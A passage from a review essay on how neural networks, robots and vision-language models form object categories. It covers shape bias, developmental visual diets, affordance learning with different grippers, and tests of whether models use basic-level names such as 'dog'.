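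The shape-bias ratio can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by generating sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it recognises both, so it has to use how the pieces are arranged. Training on repainted pictures raised the usual shape bias but barely changed this score. Of two networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on labelled photographs recognised 24% of the pairs, while SigLIP, trained on images and text, recognised 78%. The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance.

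Language may help to explain such differences. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models of the time on the original mixed pictures. When the models chose from a list of names, most followed shape in 53% to 74% of their answers. Rewording the question could move one model's share of shape answers from 49% to 72%, so part of the preference lay in how the model used visual information. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language to image networks' training also shifted them towards shape.

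These results resemble the effect of names on toddlers, but a network can recognise the rearranged pictures without learning from words. DINOv2 learned from images alone and was among the best networks at this task.

### Starting with poor eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, whereas networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements of human eyesight into a training schedule that runs from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life. The pictures were blurred at first, with little colour and no faint detail, and gradually became normal. All the tests used sharp pictures.

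The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 1.5 million photographs. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34%. One version of the schedule raised it to 70% and slightly improved accuracy, and the most extreme version raised it to 90%, about the same as a four-year-old's. The bias appeared early, at a simulated age of about 20 months. It was weaker when the researchers shuffled the stages to mix sharp and degraded pictures in random order.

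Blur contributed surprisingly little to the shape bias. Copying only the development of sharpness produced a shape bias of 41%, while copying only the development of contrast sensitivity produced 73%. To imitate an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast, Lu and colleagues split each picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and deleted the weakest. The strong patterns mostly carry outlines, while the weak ones carry more of the texture.

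The networks also did better on a test that doesn't mix shapes with textures. The most extreme version recognised 36% of abstract shapes hidden in scenes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on repainted pictures. This makes it less likely that the schedule merely trained networks to ignore texture. The result does not show that infants acquire the shape bias in this way, because the researchers chose the schedule's settings partly for how much shape bias they produced.

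### A body, a diet or an objective

None of these networks could touch anything, so a learner can come to rely on shape without acting on objects. The training pictures have the clearest effect, since changing them shifted the bias even when the network's design and task stayed the same. The effect of the training objective is harder to judge. It made little difference in Hermann's comparisons. Self-supervised and language-trained networks did best with the rearranged pictures, but they had often trained on far more data. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as the standard ImageNet collection.

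A child's body provides much of the experience the child learns from. Immature eyes and an immature brain filter what an infant sees, and hands turn objects around and bring them close. Smith's experiments suggest that handling objects also contributes something that watching does not. A programmer can imitate an infant's poor eyesight with a filter, so the body is not the only source of the right experience.

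A shape bias does not give a network the human basic level. The mixed pictures cannot test whether a network prefers that level, because nearly all of the 16 possible answers were basic names such as "chair" and "dog". Shape can explain why a learner would avoid "furniture", whose members have no common outline, but not why it would stop at "chair". Outlines usually overlap even more within subordinate categories, so a learner seeking only the closest match in shape would prefer "kitchen chair".

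Lu's ordinary network had a shape bias of only 34% after training on photographs labelled with 565 basic-level categories, so learning human basic categories did not make it rely on shape as people do. The most extreme schedule produced a nearly human shape bias even with ImageNet, where the network had to learn narrower categories such as breeds of dog.

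## Robots that learn categories by acting

Networks trained on photographs can learn to rely on shape, but studying them cannot show what acting on objects would add. A robot can push, lift and drop objects, and its programmers decide whether it ever encounters human words for them. They can also replace its hand without changing anything else, which is not possible with an animal such as a pigeon.

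### Pushes, grasps and effects

Roboticists call the usual method affordance learning. The robot records an object's features, such as its shape and size, then performs an action, such as a push, and records the effect. After many trials, it has learned how features, actions and effects are related and can predict one from the other two.

Suppose a robot has a gripper that opens to 8 cm. In this invented example, it pushes each of four objects ten times and tries to grasp each of them ten times:

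| Object | Rolled when pushed | Rose when grasped |
|---|---|---|
| Small ball, 6 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Small box, 6 cm | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Large ball, 12 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Large box, 12 cm | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The balls rolled in 18 of 20 pushes and the boxes in one of 20, so the robot estimates a 0.9 probability that the next ball will roll and a 0.05 probability that the next box will. It can also infer an object's category from how it moves. If an unseen object rolls when pushed, and balls and boxes are equally common, the probability that it is a ball is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. To raise the small box, the robot should grasp it.

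In 2008, Luis Montesano and colleagues built a system of this kind and tested it on balls and boxes of different sizes. The robot tapped, touched and grasped the objects, and learned a network of causes and effects from how fast the object and the hand moved and whether they were in contact. Such a network can connect "round" to "rolls" without forming a category like "ball". *Gaussian Mixture Models for Affordance Learning using Bayesian Networks* (2024), which describes their method, notes that an object's properties matter more than the object itself for producing an effect.

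### Buckets and upside-down buckets

Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues (2011), in *A Behavior-Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories*, had a robot handle objects and then group them. The robot had two arms, three-fingered hands, a microphone and a camera that measures depth. The researchers used ten containers, including buckets, baskets and a flower pot, and counted each as two objects, one upright and one upside down. The robot dropped a small block above each object, then grasped, moved, shook, flipped and dropped the object itself. It did this 100 times with each of the 20 objects, for 12,000 actions in total.

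For each action, a program first sorted the sounds into types, with no labels from people. It then counted how often each type occurred with each object and grouped the objects with similar counts. The counts mattered because a single trial could mislead: the block landed inside an upright container only about 70% of the time. The program did the same with the movements of the block and the object, which gave 12 groupings in all. The table compares them with a person's division into containers and non-containers:

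| Action | Grouping by sound | Grouping by movement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the block | 1 object misplaced | 8 misplaced |
| Grasp | all 20 objects together | 4 misplaced |
| Move | all 20 objects together | 3 misplaced |
| Shake | 4 misplaced | 2 misplaced |
| Flip | perfect | nearly perfect |
| Drop the object | no useful division | no useful division |

Some of the mistakes reflected another real property of the objects. Two wicker baskets and a foam bucket muffled the block, so they sounded like non-containers when the robot shook them. When it dropped the block, they formed a third group.

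The program then searched for the grouping that agreed best with all 12. It produced two groups, which matched the person's division except for one object. Using these groups and depth pictures of the 20 objects, the robot correctly classified 29 of 30 new objects by sight, missing only a mixing bowl.

The robot succeeded in forming a category without human labels, but the researchers had made containment easy to find. They chose the actions, supplied a loose block, and made half of the objects containers. The final grouping was also somewhat unstable. When the researchers shuffled the order of the data, only 62 of 100 runs reproduced it.

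The category also differs from the ones people name. When a bucket was turned over, the robot grouped it with upside-down flower pots instead of containers, though a person would still call it a bucket.

### Solid, rollable, hollow and unstable

Ugur and Piater (2015), in *Bottom-Up Learning of Object Categories, Action Effects and Logical Rules*, defined an object's category as the list of effects a robot can expect from it. A simulated arm picked up boxes, balls, cylinders and hollow shapes, released them, and poked them from the front, the side and above. For each action, a program sorted the effects into types. Every object could be picked up, so that action distinguished nothing. The other four had two possible effects each, which allowed 16 combinations, but the researchers needed only four categories:

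| Category | When released | When poked from the front or side | When poked from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | stays put | slides | stops the finger |
| Rollable | stays put | rolls off the table | stops the finger |
| Hollow | stays put | slides | lets the finger in |
| Unstable | tumbles | not known | not known |

The researchers added the names afterwards. Very few combinations were needed, which suggests that certain effects occur together, as wings and feathers do, although simple shapes probably exaggerate this.

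The robot next learned rules for predicting an object's category from its appearance, and for predicting what would happen when it stacked one object on another. A real robot arm could use these rules to plan a tower. Given two cups, a coffee mug and a ball, it nested the cups and mug from largest to smallest and put the ball on top. A plan for five objects, including a salt container, worked once and failed once. Ugur and Piater blamed the failure partly on errors in locating the objects, and found that real stacks fell more easily than simulated ones.

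These categories are better than human ones for building towers. It doesn't matter whether something is a cup or a mug, as long as another object fits inside it.

### Why "rollable" is not a basic level

A ball, an apple and a can on its side are all rollable, but people put them in three basic categories and probably three superordinate ones. The can stops being rollable when someone stands it upright, whereas an object's basic name stays the same whatever its position.

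A deeper problem with looking for a basic level among such classes is that two classes can overlap without either containing the other. In the invented example, the small ball is both rollable and graspable, the large ball is only rollable and the small box is only graspable. The rollable and graspable classes therefore cannot be two levels of one taxonomy, and there is no middle level to prefer. A programmer could divide the objects first by rolling or first by grasping, and the results would give no reason to choose either order.

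Giving the robot more actions might bring its categories closer to human ones. A chair, a ball and a cup would behave differently under enough kinds of handling, even if some pairs of actions failed to separate them. But if the robot recorded every difference, each object would end up in its own category. The robot would need a rule for when to stop dividing categories, such as category utility, and none of these three systems used such a rule to compare levels.

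Combining the effects of actions with appearance may also help. Griffith and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which a robot looked at, squeezed and shook 40 toys from eight human categories. When it combined sight, sound and hardness, it formed groups that closely resembled the human ones. The robot seems to have learned something like ordinary kinds of object, but much of its information came from looking, and the researchers chose toys from categories people already recognised.

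### Changing the gripper

An early mobile robot by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, which Griffith and colleagues also describe, learned to carry small objects, push medium ones and ignore those too big to move. A stronger robot would presumably have put the boundaries elsewhere. To predict such differences, a program needs information about the body as well as the object. *Learning at the Ends* (2018) uses a network that estimates

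P(E | M, O, A)

where E is how far the object moves, O is its features, A is the action and M is the features of the hand or tool.

Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, changed only one part of the body. They simulated one arm with two grippers that differed in how far they opened, 85 mm or 140 mm. The table shows which round objects each gripper could hold around the body:

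| Object | 85 mm gripper | 140 mm gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest mug | yes | yes |
| Two wider mugs | no | yes |
| Soup can | yes | yes |
| Coffee can | no | yes |
| Pitcher | no | no |

The narrow gripper groups one mug with the soup can and the other two with the coffee can and the pitcher. The wide gripper groups all three mugs together, but it also includes both cans. If a robot formed categories from this action alone, it would not form the category "mug" with either gripper.

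The researchers also trained a network to mark the parts of an object that a robot could hold. When they trained it on the narrow gripper's trials and tested it on the wide gripper, the areas it marked for holding an object around its body overlapped with the correct areas by only 27%, compared with 63% after training on the wide gripper. A robot that can't perform an action gets almost no examples of that action succeeding. Giving the network a 21-number description of the robot's body helped much less, raising the average overlap by 1.18 percentage points.

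In *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences*, Aktas, Nagai and colleagues (2024) studied what two robots could learn in common. Their network combines an object, an action and an effect into one list of numbers, and can use that list to fill in a missing object, action or effect. In one simulation, an arm with a large hand could lift all ten objects, but a Baxter robot with a smaller gripper could lift only five. The network could treat the two robots' grasps as equivalent only for the smaller objects.

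In another simulation, two robots pushed objects to test which would roll. The network was trained on every object except a cone, then shown a demonstration of one robot pushing the cone. It correctly predicted what would happen when the other robot pushed it. Transfer failed when the new object behaved unlike anything in the original training, as when a network trained only on spheres was shown a cone. Rolling depends mostly on the object and the table, so what is learned about it with one robot transfers to another more easily than what is learned about grasping.

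### Human hands in the training data

Trials are slow and can damage things, so many robots also learn from other sources. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, asked how well human knowledge can replace a robot's own trials. Annotators marked where a person would touch each of 2,137 objects to grasp, push, drag or tilt it, and a simulation found where a two-fingered gripper could succeed. The two sets of regions overlapped on little more than 30% of the total area they covered, and on less than 20% when the researchers counted only the gripper's best regions.

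With a real robot arm, using the human marks directly succeeded in 58.3% of trials. A network that adapted them to the gripper raised this to 86.5%. The marks helped most with unfamiliar kinds of object. For these, the network's predictions overlapped with the correct areas by 44% on average with the marks and 34% without them, compared with 69% and 67% for familiar kinds.

These networks represent where to touch an object relative to a robot's body, but people supplied the list of actions and, in Zhang's case, 80 named object categories. Zhang and colleagues also cite systems that learn what to do with objects from videos of people. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, can take even more from people. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, started from vision-language models trained on material from the web. If such a robot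 handled all mugs alike, it could be because it had learned the word "mug", regardless of what gripper it had.

### Would "mug" survive?

Changing a robot's body clearly changes classes such as "graspable". Like Warren's work on stairs, these results show that affordances depend on the body, but they don't show that kinds of object do.

Griffith's 12 groupings all came from one robot, but they are more informative because they show what it would have concluded with fewer actions or senses. If it had only grasped things and listened, it would have put all 20 objects in one category. Yet seven of the 12 groupings separated containers from non-containers better than chance. *Object Categorization in the Sink* (Griffith, Sukhoy and colleagues, 2012) found the same division from the sound and feel of running water falling on the objects. A hollow has so many effects that robots with quite different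 bodies could discover it.

An observer with no arms might also discover the distinction between containers and non-containers. When the researchers analysed the depth pictures of the 20 objects without labels, the main pattern of variation, accounting for 43% of the differences, was a bulge typical of non-containers. The next two patterns, together accounting for 40%, were typical of containers. This favours the world-structure account, at least for a property as visible as being hollow, but the researchers did not check whether grouping the pictures alone would have produced the same two categories.

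Aktas's grasping experiment comes closest to directly measuring how a change of body affects categories, because two robots acted on the same objects. But the researchers chose in advance which affordance the network would learn, so the experiment could not show whether the robots would have divided the objects differently on their own. Yaseen's mugs and cans would suit a test of this. Two robots, identical except for their grippers, would handle several examples of each object and group them by appearance, sound, weight and every effect they could produce, with no human labels. If the body account is right, the robot with the narrow gripper should split the mugs into separate groups or prefer another level of category. If it kept the mugs together, their shared features, such as handles and openings, would have outweighed the difference in grip.

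## Language and vision models: is the human level inherited or found again?

A robot that treats all mugs alike may only have learned the word "mug", and AI models that describe pictures raise the same doubt. A vision-language model that calls a beagle "a dog" could have come to use the basic level in three ways.

A model that labels a picture "dog" could be copying people. Such models learn from pictures with human captions, and if caption writers name things as Rosch's students did, the word "dog" appears in those captions far more often than "beagle" or "animal". The model may instead have found the same clusters as people independently, because pictures of dogs look more like one another than like pictures of cats or chairs. Or it may use the label "dog" because companies usually train chat models further to give answers that people rate highly, and most people who ask what is in a picture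 probably want to hear "a dog".

A model might say "dog" because it copies the words people use, because it finds the same clusters people do, or because that level serves its listener or earns it reward. The answer alone can't show which explanation is right, but the three lead to different predictions. If models copy, their preferred level should change when the words in their training data change. If they find clusters, a model that has never seen a word should still group things at the human level. If they serve a listener or a reward, the same model should change level when either one changes. Copying and serving both fit the communication account, while finding the clusters again would support the world-structure account.

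### Naming 28,250 pictures

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two downloadable models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They showed each model 50 photographs from each of the 565 categories in Ecoset, which have common, concrete names such as "antelope" and "balloon". They asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words" and checked whether the answer contained the category's name. In a second prompt, they told each model to say what an expert on the object is called, claim to be one and then describe the object.

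With the plain prompt, 60% of Llama's answers and 52% of Molmo's contained the basic-level name. With the expert prompt, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. Sawyer and colleagues concluded that both models favor basic-level names but, like Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers, use them less when answering as experts.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers treated any rate above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference, but Rosch's students used basic names 99% of the time. A person who didn't write the expected name for four or five pictures in ten would look very unusual.

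Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that wrongly calls an antelope a deer has still used a basic name, but the word match counts its answer as some other level. The word match could also count "sports car" as a basic name because it contains "car". *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models*, by Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, compared ways of placing a model's free answers in a taxonomy of species. Looking for a label inside the answer agreed with human annotators 24% of the time, and the best method agreed 47% of the time. Species names are harder to match than "balloon", but the result is a good reason to have people read at least a sample of the answers.

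Some answers to the expert prompt may have ended before they reached the object's name. Sawyer and colleagues cut every answer off at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that first had to state its profession had fewer left to describe the picture. In the one expert answer that the paper prints, the model calls itself a "Marinier" but still uses a basic-level name, describing a black anchor.

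The printed statistics are also wrong. The z statistic measures how many standard errors separate two percentages, and anyone can recalculate it from the paper's counts:

| Comparison | Model | Answers with the basic name | Printed z | z from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living and non-living things | Llama | 63% and 59% | 38 | 7.0 |
| Living and non-living things | Molmo | 54% and 51% | 30 | 4.4 |
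| Plain and expert prompts | Llama | 60% and 54% | 77 | 14.0 |
| Plain and expert prompts | Molmo | 52% and 49% | 17 | 7.3 |

All four differences remain significant by the usual standard. However, the test assumes that each picture is an independent trial, and a model that uses the wrong word for one anteater probably uses it for most of the 50 anteater pictures. The effective sample size for comparing living and non-living things is therefore closer to 565 categories than to 28,250 pictures, and the difference of four percentage points could well be chance. Under the expert prompt, Molmo showed practically no such difference.

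A simple improvement would be to have people name the same photographs under the same instructions. Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024) point out that people give a range of names to one object, so a fair test should compare the whole range, not just the most common name. They found mixed evidence that vision-language models reproduce human naming preferences.

### When "dog" is too vague

Llama 3.2 and Molmo date from 2024, and research on newer models mostly treats general names as a fault because the goal is to identify breeds of dog or models of car. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that models' answers are mostly correct but tend to be generic. On the hardest pictures, where the categories are very difficult to tell apart, almost 75% of the answers were correct but too general. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image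 Classifiers* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to give the most specific label and avoid terms like "dog", "car" and "bird". All three are basic-level names, so the prompt's writers evidently expected the model to use them.

These results fit a preference for the basic level but do not establish one. A general answer about a sparrow could be "bird" or "animal", and the 75% figure includes both. Caution could also explain the results, because a model that is uncertain of the breed is still right if it says "dog". Similarly, people under time pressure did better with "animal" than with "dog".

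Lack of knowledge only partly explains why the model's answers are too general. When the researchers took 64 answers to each picture and kept the best, that answer was often much more precise, although many were still too general. *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition* (2025) found something similar in a model called Idefics2. A simple classifier could tell apart the model's descriptions of 37 cat and dog breeds, but its internal representations of the breeds' names were poorly separated. A model may therefore be able to describe how a beagle differs from a basset hound and still have trouble naming the breed in a picture.

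Models can also change level on request. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues asked for answers at various levels of detail and found that larger commercial models complied better than smaller public ones. Models need this ability to serve different listeners, but following a request for detail is different from choosing "dog" when no level is requested. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may strengthen the preference for basic names, because raters may favour them. Researchers could test this on an existing model by giving it the same pictures before and after that stage of training. They could also tell it that the question comes from a two-year-old or a birdwatcher.

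### Same pictures, different labels

Copying is easier to test, because researchers can choose the words a network learns. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) compared four networks trained on labels at different levels. The researchers then showed each network one or three examples of a category and estimated how far it would extend the category to other things. After seeing one dalmatian, a learner with a basic-level bias extends the category to dogs in general.

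The network that had learned only subordinate labels showed this bias extremely weakly. Networks that had also learned basic labels showed it strongly, and much as people do, they became less likely to extend a name after three examples of the same subordinate kind. The basic labels clearly accounted for most of the bias. But the first network's labels gave it no reason to group dalmatians with beagles, so it must have learned some of that grouping from the pictures.

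A related question is whether current models get their taxonomies from text or from images. Qin, Varghese and colleagues, in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with vision-language models built on top of them. They turned 1,342 pictures into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about them, replacing words in the questions with more general ones. For example, a model might read about a scene with a dog and then be asked about an animal. It got credit only if it also answered correctly when the question named four other categories that did not apply.

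In six of the seven pairs, the model that had also learned from images did better, although the test contained no images. Qin and colleagues concluded that learning from images helps a model use a taxonomy it already has, rather than teaching it new facts about which categories include which. When they asked questions such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models' internal arrangements of categories were also nearly the same within each pair, with correlations of at least 0.95.

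So text alone seems to supply most of the taxonomy, which favours copying. The study concerns knowledge and not preference, though.

If models learn categories from human talk, they should match people least on the categories people talk about least. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied categories below the basic level, which Rosch's students seldom used. They asked Italian speakers for examples of 187 concrete words (for "bear", someone might say "grizzly bear"). They then tested text and vision models on producing such examples, working out a category from its examples, and judging which examples are typical. Agreement with people was low overall and varied considerably between subject areas. This fits the prediction, but the study did not run the same three tasks at the basic level, so we can't tell from it whether models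 match people better there.

### Ratings of touch and movement

Copying from text is also limited because people may not write much about how it feels to lower themselves into a chair. This limit matters more to the body account. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words, using the same instructions as the thousands of people who had already rated them. Some ratings concerned qualities such as pleasantness, size and concreteness. Others, like those van Hoef and colleagues used, covered six senses and actions of five parts of the body.

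They then asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. With four models and 18 kinds of rating, there were 72 comparisons:

| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which the model agreed as well as people did |
|---|---|
| Neither sense nor movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six successes with senses and movement were GPT-4's. It did well on touch and on actions of the hand and arm. Among the movements, it did worst on those of the torso, which people use when they sit down. The failures are more convincing than the successes because the standard was fairly lenient. One person's ratings are erratic, and a model that always gives a typical answer can agree with individuals better than they agree with each other.

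Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores on movement. People may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in ratings connected with vision, and the strength of that connection explained 70% of the variation in improvement. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the images in GPT-4's training. But GPT-4 was a better model in many ways, and the same calculation for Gemini and PaLM, Google's corresponding pair, gave only 26%.

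All these models are now old. GPT-3, from 2020, is older still, so its failures on unusual uses of objects are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4 had already reproduced the human divide between things to handle and things to sit or stand on. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, taste and smell, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. Because the average combines movement with scales such as emotion and morality, it does not show whether the gap in movement has closed.

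The models did much worse when they had to generate features themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues had them list whatever they associated with 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and sorted the answers into four types. No model's profile of answer types correlated with people's above 0.37, and larger models did no better on this task. The models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned senses and movements about as often as people did, but for different nouns.

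The basic level also depends on what comes to mind unprompted, and Rosch's evidence for it included features that people listed freely. A model that rates features well when asked could still produce a different list for "chair", and category utility calculated from that list might peak at another level. This is a guess, because abstract nouns are the hardest case. A poor rating for the torso also doesn't mean that a feature is missing. A model can underestimate how much sitting involves the torso and still have learned from many sentences that people sit on chairs.

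### Clusters without names

Self-supervised vision models, which learn without labels or captions, come closer to testing whether the human level can be learned from images alone. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared 27 kinds of network with people's judgments of which objects are alike, taken from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three objects.

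The researchers made a table of the distances between all 1,854 objects for people and for each network. A program then tried to match the objects in each network's table to those in the people's table without knowing which object was which. If people and a network place a chair at similar distances from everything else, the program should match chair with chair. For some networks trained on images and text, it matched about 20% of objects correctly. No self-supervised network did better than chance, and the best reached 1.46% even when the researchers kept the most favourable of 500 attempts.

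The amount of training does not explain this, because that network learned from a billion images, while one of the successful ones learned from 12 million images with captions. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is important for capturing the fine detail of human similarity judgments. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) likewise found that a broad class of vision models lacks the multiple levels of human concepts. It addressed this by training the models further on artificial data derived from human judgments, which is another way of copying those levels from people.

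Self-supervised networks did better with broad categories. For most of them, clusters of their representations matched 20 human categories, such as animal, furniture and vehicle, about as well as clusters from networks trained with labels. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) found that such clusters rarely mixed artefacts with natural things, even for kinds of object that were new to the network. But animal and furniture are superordinate categories. The comparison used one picture of each object, so it could not show whether several chairs would form a cluster of their own.

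In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024), Lowe, Haurum and colleagues sorted pictures of 10,000 species of plants and animals into clusters and compared these with biologists' classifications at different levels. The clusters accounted for much of the information in the broadest ranks, down to classes such as birds and mammals, but at most 10% of the information about species. For insects, the clusters best matched orders, such as beetles.

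The score favours broad categories, just as cue validity does, which makes its apparent match with the human level, at everyday names like "bird" and "beetle", less impressive. If a program splits birds into ten clusters that contain nothing else, knowing a picture's cluster is enough to tell whether it shows a bird, even though the program never put birds together. Order was also the broadest rank the researchers tested for insects, so a broader one could not have scored best.

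A score that also penalises splitting gives a more interesting answer. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and Petersson (2026), in *InfoTaxa*, used one on 47,260 pictures of insects and compared their results with earlier ones for DINO, a self-supervised network. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance:

| Rank | Example | DINO (approximate) | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | beetles | 0.25 | 0.53 |
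| Family | ladybirds | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Genus | one group of similar ladybirds | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Species | seven-spot ladybird | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Both networks' clusters match a middle taxonomic rank best. BioCLIP 2 was trained with biologists' names, so only DINO shows what a network finds without them. The settings could also have produced BioCLIP 2's peak, because every cluster had to contain at least 100 pictures and the average species had only 11. But family still matched best when another program received the correct number of groups for each rank.

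This is the closest anyone has reported to a basic level in a network trained without labels, and it suggests that a middle level can stand out in pictures alone. It is harder to say whether this is the human level, because English names for insects refer to both families (ants, ladybirds) and orders (beetles). A similar experiment with furniture would need many pictures of kitchen chairs, armchairs, tables and beds.

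### Who framed the pictures

Even a clear match between a vision model's categories and the human basic level would not show that every observer would find that level, because people chose the training pictures. DINO and all of Lowe's networks learned from ImageNet. According to *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021), ImageNet photographs usually show one object in the centre, and its categories are similar in size and visibly distinct.

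The framing matters because many self-supervised networks learn by comparing pieces of photographs. In a common method, a program cuts two random pieces from one photograph and trains the network to represent them alike, while keeping pieces of different photographs apart. If the photographer has centred a single dog, one piece may contain an ear and the other a tail, and the network learns from this framing that ears and tails belong to one thing. If the photograph shows a dining room, one piece may contain a chair and the other a table, and the network learns to treat chairs and tables as alike. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) calls ImageNet's framing highly advantageous for this reason, and reports signs that such cropping harms learning when pictures show whole scenes.

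The number of pictures matters too, because category utility depends on how common each category is. ImageNet has pictures of so many breeds that dogs are far more common there than in most people's lives, and removing the labels doesn't change this.

Without such help, networks can form groups that people would not choose. When Lowe and colleagues gave their networks photographs of house numbers, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits more than which digit was shown. That is a valid way to sort the photographs, but it doesn't help someone find an address. Placing objects on unrelated backgrounds also disturbed most of the self-supervised networks more than it disturbed networks trained with labels.

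*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trained networks on the visual experience of individual young children, so no photographer had chosen the images. What the networks learned did not correspond strictly to abstract categories, but a classifier trained on it could recognize many categories with high accuracy, even in examples it had not seen. Like the pigeons' success with chairs, this leaves open whether the networks would have grouped things that way unaided. The children's bodies also affected which images the networks received, since children turn toward what interests them and pick up things that fit their hands.

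A cleaner test would use pictures whose subjects nobody chose, such as photographs taken every minute by cameras fixed at many places in a forest. Researchers could train a self-supervised network on these pictures alone and check whether its clusters best match "animal", "bird" or "robin", using a score that penalises both merging categories and splitting them.
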